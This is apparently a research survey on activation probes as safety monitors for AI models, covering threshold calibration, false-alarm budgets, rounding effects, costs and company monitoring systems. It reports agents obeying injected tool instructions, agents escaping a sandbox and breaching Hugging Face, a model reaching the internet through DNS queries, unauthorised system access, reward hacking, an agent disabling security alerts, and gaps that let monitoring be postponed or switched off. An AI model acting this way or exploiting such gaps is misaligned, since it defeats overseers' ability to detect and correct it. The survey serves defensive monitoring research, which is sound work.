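Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested how well probes work once somebody has to fix a threshold in advance. The study set budgets of 5% and 10% for false alarms, each with 95% confidence, in four settings:

- **High-stakes messages:** the probe judges whether a user's message concerns a high-stakes situation.
- **Refusals:** before Llama 3.2 3B starts its answer, the probe predicts whether it will refuse.
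- **Hijacked agents:** in the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. The probe predicts whether the agent will carry it out.
- **Browser agents:** the probe predicts whether an agent that uses customer-management software will fail at its task.

The table gives the results for probes that read only activations, with the false positive rate on the test data in brackets.

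| Setting | Harmless cases for calibration | AUROC | Caught at 5% budget | Caught at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 94.5% | 50.0% (1.0%) | 64.6% (2.0%) |
| Refusals | 372 | 93.4% | 71.9% (1.8%) | 77.8% (8.7%) |
| Hijacked agents | 100 | 80.3% | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| Browser agents | 23 | 87.4% | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao decided beforehand that a useful monitor should catch at least 80% at both budgets, and none did. At the 5% budget, adding activations to a text-based monitor still raised recall from 38% to 64% for high-stakes messages and from 61% to 72% for refusals. Activations did not help with hijacked agents.

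A larger calibration set allows a lower threshold. With 69 examples and a false-alarm budget of 5%, the threshold has to be the highest score. With 372, it can be the twelfth highest, for which the 95% confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is 4.85%. Part of the poor recall on high-stakes messages may be due to too little calibration data, since the monitor raised only a fifth of the false alarms it was allowed.

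For hijacked agents, Gao also tried a probe that averages the activations over the whole request. Its AUROC was 92.2% on individual attempts, but at the 5% false-alarm budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the attacker. This can happen because the AUROC compares every bad case with every harmless one, while the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring harmless cases. Suppose 6 of 100 harmless cases score above every bad case and the other 94 score below them all. The AUROC is 94%, but any threshold that allows at most five false alarms catches no bad cases.

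AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive budget can move in opposite directions. When Gao trained the refusal probe for low false positive rates, its AUROC fell from 93.4% to 91.8%, while recall at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Gao had already seen the test results and so treats this finding as exploratory. A similar attempt for the 5% budget cut recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

No threshold could meet either false-alarm budget for browser agents, because even the highest of the 23 scores guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 12.2%, which is above both budgets. Gao therefore left the alarm off and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success. The 23 scores correspond to distinct task templates. The study had far more recordings than that, and the test data alone contained 2,237 moments at which the agent was about to act, but recordings from the same template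 tend to resemble one another. Counting each recording as an independent example would have produced a threshold with a false guarantee.

### How a 10% budget became 18.67%

In the hijacked-agent setting, the monitor exceeded its false-alarm budget despite having enough calibration data. Gao set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores, which gave a 95% upper confidence limit of 8.92% on the false-alarm rate. In the test, 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.67%) raised an alarm. The true rate is uncertain with so few cases, but the lower end of the 95% interval is 10.6%, still above that limit.

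An unlucky calibration set is unlikely to explain the 14 false alarms. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, about four of the 75 should have raised an alarm, and the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.17%. The guarantee assumes that all the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and Gao concludes that the calibration and test cases came from different ones. The two sets used different user tasks, and the scores apparently depended on the task. The model, probe and threshold stayed the same. Cases built on the same user task may also not have been fully independent, which would make 14 or more false alarms more likely than 0.17%. Either way, the operator gets almost twice the promised number of false alarms.

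The 95% confidence accounts only for chance in which examples were drawn for calibration. It does not account for users starting to ask for different things, or for prompts becoming much longer than those in the calibration data, as happened with some of the Gemini probes. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that help plan engine maintenance, and its calibration data must likewise come from the conditions in which the monitor will be used.

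A bigger change can make the scores useless at any threshold. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of hijacked agents, and tested them on a second benchmark, AgentDojo. The detectors had AUROCs between 47% and 52%, no better than guessing, although one of the same designs reached 99.6% when trained and tested within AgentDojo. A language model that reviewed the agent's actions reached 93.0% without training on either benchmark.

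A rise in false alarms is fairly easy to notice. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the share that raises an alarm is almost the same as the false positive rate, so an operator can track that rate without labelling anything. A fall in recall is much harder to notice, because the missed cases look like ordinary traffic.

### The same probe on a busier server

The score compared with the threshold can also vary when the text is the same. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding depends on the order of additions, which can depend on how many requests the server processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how this affects probes.

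Khatri trained 768 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B to recognise either spam messages or positive film reviews. Each probe was trained on activations recorded at a batch size of 4 in one number format. Khatri then ran the probes on activations recorded at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in float32, float16 and bfloat16, and counted how often the classification of the same example changed.

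| Where the probe reads | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Verdicts that changed | Changed where the text stayed the same | Changed where the text differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

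Most of the changes don't show up in accuracy because they cancel out. If 14 verdicts in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 14 others go from wrong to right, 28 verdicts have changed but the accuracy is the same. In Khatri's tests, individual verdicts changed two to nine times as often as you would expect from the accuracy figures. The changes went almost equally in both directions, and the ranking of examples barely moved, with AUROC changing by at most 0.05 percentage points. Most of the affected examples were very close to the threshold.

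The last two columns show that rounding rarely changes a probe's verdict directly and mostly does so by changing what the model writes. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. In bfloat16, changing the batch size led to a different token in 25% of cases by the 20th token, even though the model always chose the most probable token. In float32, changing the batch size changed no tokens or verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

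A probe that reads only the prompt can therefore move between servers with little risk. For probes that read the answer, Khatri recommends using software whose results don't depend on the batch size, or rerunning the finished text through the model in a fixed way before applying the probe. Otherwise, an investigator who replays a conversation to check an alarm may get a different answer that doesn't trigger it.

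Khatri had to leave out one combination because Gemma 3 4B produced activations too large for float16, and 80% of the recorded data became NaN. A server that runs probes should check for NaN before comparing a score with the threshold, because a NaN score can pass that test without raising an alarm.

These results may be too favourable for safety monitors. The tasks were easy, with accuracy as high as 99% on spam detection, and the batches were small compared with those of a commercial service. On harder tasks, more cases lie near the threshold, so more verdicts would probably change.

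### Many chances for a false alarm

A monitor that checks every step of an agent's work has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless step has a 5% chance of raising one and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-step session is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. Steps in real sessions are rarely independent. The rate per session could be as low as 5% if sessions with any false alarms have one at every step, or as high as 50% if no session has more than one. An operator who sends people to investigate sessions therefore needs to know the rate per session, which can't be calculated from the rate per step alone.

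One correction is to calibrate on whole sessions. The operator records the highest score in each harmless session and sets the threshold from those maxima, using the same formula as before. A limit of 5% then requires at least 59 harmless sessions, however many steps each one has. In *ConfGuard*, a monitor with thresholds set from individual time windows wrongly withheld a decision on an average of 9.8% of the engines that ran until they failed, which missed its target. With thresholds set from whole engine histories, it met the target in every test.

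The price is a higher threshold and more missed cases. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, measured this for agents that answer questions in several steps. After each step, a language model estimated the agent's chance of success, and the monitor tried to flag sessions that would end in a wrong answer. With a budget of 40% for false alarms on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the results were:

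| Method | Failing sessions caught | Successful sessions with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm whenever the estimate falls below 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Threshold from whole sessions | 36% | 12% |
| Accumulated evidence, with a threshold from whole sessions | 78% | 31% |

The correction brought false alarms within the budget but missed almost two thirds of the failing sessions. It also used less than a third of the budget, possibly because the language model repeatedly gave the same few round numbers, which leaves few places to put a threshold.

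The last method, e-valuator, recovers most of the loss by considering the whole sequence of scores instead of the single worst one. After each step, it computes

ratio = probability of these scores in a failing session / probability of these scores in a successful session

Suppose a low score is three times as likely in failing sessions as in successful ones, and steps are independent. Three low scores in a row then give a likelihood ratio of 27. In successful sessions, the ratio averages 1 at every step. If more than one successful session in 20 ever reached a ratio of 20, a monitor that stopped each session at that point would record an average above 1, which is impossible. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5% per session, no matter how often the monitor checks the ratio. This result is called Ville's inequality.

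The inequality holds exactly only if the two probabilities are exact, and in practice software has to estimate them from past sessions. On HotpotQA, a method that relied on a version of the inequality had a false alarm rate of 41%, slightly above the 40% limit. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set e-valuator's threshold from the highest ratios in recorded sessions, and found that a few hundred sessions were enough.

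Accumulating evidence does not always help. On mathematics problems and harmful conversations, Schirmer and colleagues found that a single threshold on the raw score, calibrated on whole sequences, performed about as well as e-valuator and raised alarms earlier. On the mathematics problems, it typically flagged a wrong solution about halfway through. The scores came from models trained to judge each step or answer, which may explain why accumulating evidence helped less.

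The correction can reduce detection far more when the allowed false-alarm rate is low. In the hijacked-agent setting, a case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task, and Gao counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent behaved safely. When Gao recalibrated the text-based monitor for a single attempt per case, it caught 5 of 14 hijacked cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. With ten attempts, it caught 2 of 38. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a threshold calibrated for agents that try once can't be reused unchanged for agents that retry.

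## What do the checks cost, and who runs them?

A linear probe does about one two-millionth of the arithmetic of the model it monitors, so scoring accounts for only a small share of the resources needed to use one. The operator also has to extract the activations from the model, decide how many to keep, handle the alarms, and replace the probe when the model changes. According to Gao, any claim about a monitor should specify its latency, memory use, review burden, and the losses caused by intervening.

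### Capturing and storing activations

A server overwrites a layer's output soon after the next layer has used it, so a monitor must read or copy it before then. In a 16-bit format, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers takes 8 kilobytes per token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that is about 8 megabytes for one layer, or 262 megabytes for all layers of a 32-layer model.

Scoring the activations on the chip that computed them and keeping only the score has the lowest overhead. This adds 0.7% to running time for GAVEL's detectors and about 0.1% at most for the jailbreak detector that compares a model's layers, while checksums add 6–13%. Both detector figures come from small models in research set-ups and exclude the engineering work of adding a monitor to commercial serving software, as well as everything that happens after an alarm.

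Storing the activations takes far more space than storing the text. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If each had 2,000 tokens of about 4 bytes each, the text would fill roughly 4 terabytes. A single layer's activations, at 4,096 numbers per token, would fill 7.9 petabytes, about 2,000 times as much.

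An operator rarely needs to keep the activations, though. Gao points out that the input text determines a fixed model's activations, so an investigator who has the text and the right version of the model can recompute them. Rounding may change the numbers slightly, but Khatri found that this rarely changes a probe's classification if the text is the same.

### Reading the text a second time

Recomputing activations is reasonable for a few suspicious conversations but not for every conversation. A probe adds little computation only when it reads activations the model has already produced. If the operator instead probes a second model, they have to run that whole model on the text.

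A company that rents access to a closed model receives only text, so only the provider can probe the model itself. Another operator might keep an old model running because it has a good probe. In both cases, using a probe means running a model only for that purpose, so the probe no longer takes less computation than a text monitor. In the comparison by Guan and colleagues, running the 32-billion-weight Qwen model only to supply a probe would take about eight times as much computation as the text monitor Qwen3Guard, which was slightly more accurate.

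The main drawback of replaying the text is the extra computation. Replaying doesn't necessarily make a probe less accurate. Oldfield and colleagues found that monitors did almost as well with activations from a second reading as with the original ones.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which Claude assesses its own conversations without rereading them. After each response, the software adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, the conversation's priority for human review, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation. The conversation is still in the KV cache, so Claude only has to process the new tokens. If the conversation has 10,000 tokens and the instruction and assessment together have 100, Claude processes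 1% as many tokens as a second model would need just to read the conversation.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

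Self-assessment still takes far more computation than a probe, because the full model has to run for every token of the assessment. It also relies on the model to report honestly, which is a fair assumption when monitoring for misuse by the user but not for misbehavior by the model itself.

### Dealing with alarms

In the example that opened the previous section, a monitor raised 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. If a person spends five minutes on each, reviewing them all takes about 105 eight-hour days. Large operators therefore usually have a language model examine the alarms first.

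If the system acts on alarms without review, it also blocks legitimate work. In the same example, it would block 111 harmless exchanges for every bad one it stopped. That is probably worthwhile to stop instructions for making nerve gas, but not to stop a rude reply.

Gao gives a similar calculation, which subtracts the cost of false alarms and of the monitor itself from the benefit of detection, but does not measure these costs for any application. Gao also cites earlier work in which a critic, a model that judges an agent's steps, had an AUROC of 94% but still reduced the success rate when its verdicts led to interventions.

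### A new model needs a new probe

A probe's weights refer to particular positions in one model's activations. Suppose the old model represents a text by the state (1, 0) and the probe's weights are also (1, 0), so the score is 1. If a new model represents the same text by (0, 2), the score is 0, even though the new model may hold the same information. If the new model has a different number of activations per token, the old probe can't be applied to them.

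For a new model, engineers have to choose a layer, record activations for labelled examples, train and test a probe, and set a threshold. If the labels describe the text, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, the engineers can reuse the old examples and automate most of the work. If the labels describe what the model does, such as whether it will refuse, they have to collect and label examples of the new model's behaviour.

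An update can also weaken a model's own safeguards, making monitoring more important when the old probe may have stopped working. Guan and colleagues trained three models to avoid harmful answers, using pairs of better and worse answers, and then trained them further on harmless instructions. After the further training, the average success rate of one jailbreak rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. On one such model, with 14 billion weights, blocking the answers that a probe flagged reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks from 50% to 4.2%, with a small increase in refusals of harmless requests. The blocking test used replayed text, so it is evidence that a probe helps, but not that running one adds little overhead.

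Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe a probe that can move from one model to another. It reads angles instead of raw activations. Engineers choose a fixed set of texts, called anchors, and run them through both models. They then represent each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors:

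angle(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) )

Suppose the old model represents two anchors as (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its state (1, 0) is at 90° to the first and 45° to the second. If the new model represents the same anchors as (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), its state (0, 2) is also at 90° and 45° to them. A probe trained on the angles therefore gives the same score in both models.

Real models match only approximately. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so nobody has to work out which layers correspond. Preparing a new model requires one run over the 300 or 600 anchors and no labels. They tested the method on models with 3 to 12 billion weights. On average, a transferred probe kept at least 85% of its advantage over guessing (the amount by which its AUROC exceeds 50%). The table gives the AUROC for four of the tests. The transferred probe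 is the one that had worked best on other models for which labels were available.

| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Transferred | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to exam questions (MMLU) | 96.2% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Correct answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 89.1% | 73.1% | 59% |
| Unsafe exchanges (BeaverTails) | 94.9% | 86.4% | 81% |
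| Unsafe exchanges (Toxic-chat) | 87.5% | 83.6% | 90% |

The transfer can fail even when the new model's activations clearly contain the information. An operator can't be sure whether this has happened without labelled examples from the new model, and the method is meant to avoid the work of collecting them. The operator also needs harmless examples from the new model to set the threshold. A transferred probe is probably most useful as a stopgap after an update, or when the people who build the monitor can't access the deployed model or its data. Bakker and Louizos also found that anchored probes held up better than standard ones when the model changed.

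Portability makes scoring take more computation. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, comparing one token with one anchor takes 131,072 multiplications. With 600 anchors, as in the tests on unsafe exchanges, scoring takes about 79 million multiplications per token, or 1% of the computation of a model with 8 billion weights. This is still a small share, but it is about 19,000 times as much computation as a linear probe uses.

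### Probes as OpenAI's first layer

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers of monitoring for the company's AI agents: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The later layers use more computation per case. The probes check the model's activations at every token it generates, according to the forum post *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*.

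OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many problems as possible, even though this produces more false alarms. This is sensible when a machine reviews the alarms next. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. If the probes flagged 10% of all traffic, for example, the reviewer would examine 10% + 5% × 90% = 14.5%. Even if the probes flagged almost nothing, the reviewer would still examine about 5% of the traffic.

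Any case the probes miss has only a 1 in 20 chance of being in the sample, so the sample is an unreliable way to catch individual misses. It is better for finding kinds of cases that the probes repeatedly miss. If they miss 60 cases of the same kind, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one, although the reviewer still has to recognise it.

OpenAI sends internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewer without using the probes. It does the same with reinforcement learning runs for frontier models, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* gives the reason as "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes would flag too much of this traffic to be a useful filter, or that OpenAI doesn't trust them to catch enough of the problems.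 Either way, the probes save no computation on these workloads. The reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

OpenAI reports two successes for the system as a whole. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, its agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The misalignment monitors were not active in that test. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. In September, a model in a training run reached the internet through DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up addresses. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person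 began reviewing it three minutes later.

Neither success is evidence that the probes work. Diario TI doesn't say which layer raised the alarm in the replay. After the September incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models, which suggests the incident occurred in one of the runs that skip the probes.

### Anthropic's and Goodfire's probes

Anthropic uses probes in its defences against people who seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model examines the cases the probes flag, as in Google's system for Gemini. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Google's probes read a single layer and only the user's prompt, while Anthropic's read every layer and assess the prompt and answer together.

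Reading every layer of a 32-layer model involves handling 32 times as many numbers per token as reading one layer, but this is still a tiny share of the model's computation. Probes that also check the answer must keep running while the model writes, but they can catch an innocent-looking request that leads to a harmful answer. Anthropic's system did well when testers tried to break it, though Google had chosen a harder subject, cyberattacks. Both systems look for misuse by people, and neither deals with misbehaviour by the model itself or the possibility that a model learns to evade its probes during reinforcement learning.

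Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic monitors its own internal use of Claude with an automated system that reviews transcripts afterwards, using models weaker than the ones they monitor. For some of the traffic, it reviews only one transcript in 500. This lightly sampled traffic included several incidents in which Claude models accessed real systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Probes would take little enough compute to run on all of it, but they might not have recognised the incidents.

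A company that hosts a model with public weights can run probes on it without the developer's help. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models' internals, tested probes for detecting reward hacking on Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, which all have public weights. Reward hacking is when an agent gets credit for a task by cheating, for example by copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem itself. Goodfire found it in 50–96% of attempts on three benchmarks.

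The researchers began with simple made-up code examples and took the difference between average activations, the method Anthropic had used on its sleeper agents. To find out what the resulting direction represented, they looked for ordinary internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cheating that language models missed when reading the agents' reasoning, and that the probes also worked well outside their training data. Goodfire sells such tools, so it has an interest in this result.

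Cheating is so common in these tests that the number of correct alarms is a bigger problem than false alarms. Suppose 500,000 out of a million attempts involve cheating, and a probe catches 90% of those with a false positive rate of 5%. It would raise 450,000 true alarms and 25,000 false ones. About 95% of the alarms would be correct, but no team could review all 475,000. Goodfire suggests pausing runs when cheating is in progress, or using the alarms to find broken or impossible tasks and fixing them before further training.

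### Gaps in coverage and in the published figures

A monitor can't detect anything in traffic it never receives. In July and August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. An agent could postpone monitoring indefinitely by never handing control back to the user, and anyone sending a request could turn monitoring off with either of two settings. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these flaws. In March, METR's David Rein had found a similar weakness at Anthropic, where changing one setting made the system much less likely to monitor the traffic.

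Alarms also have to reach someone who can respond. Diario TI reports that, outside frontier training, OpenAI's system alerts people only during working hours, and that these alerts are switched off for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages applied to the alerts.

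OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. *How we measure alignment* states that monitors may miss misbehaviour, but does not give detection rates, false positive rates or the probes' contribution. Anthropic says most of its high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring, but according to Diario TI it publishes no percentages. Without such figures, outsiders can't calculate what share of the alarms are correct or how much the companies spend for each real incident they find.
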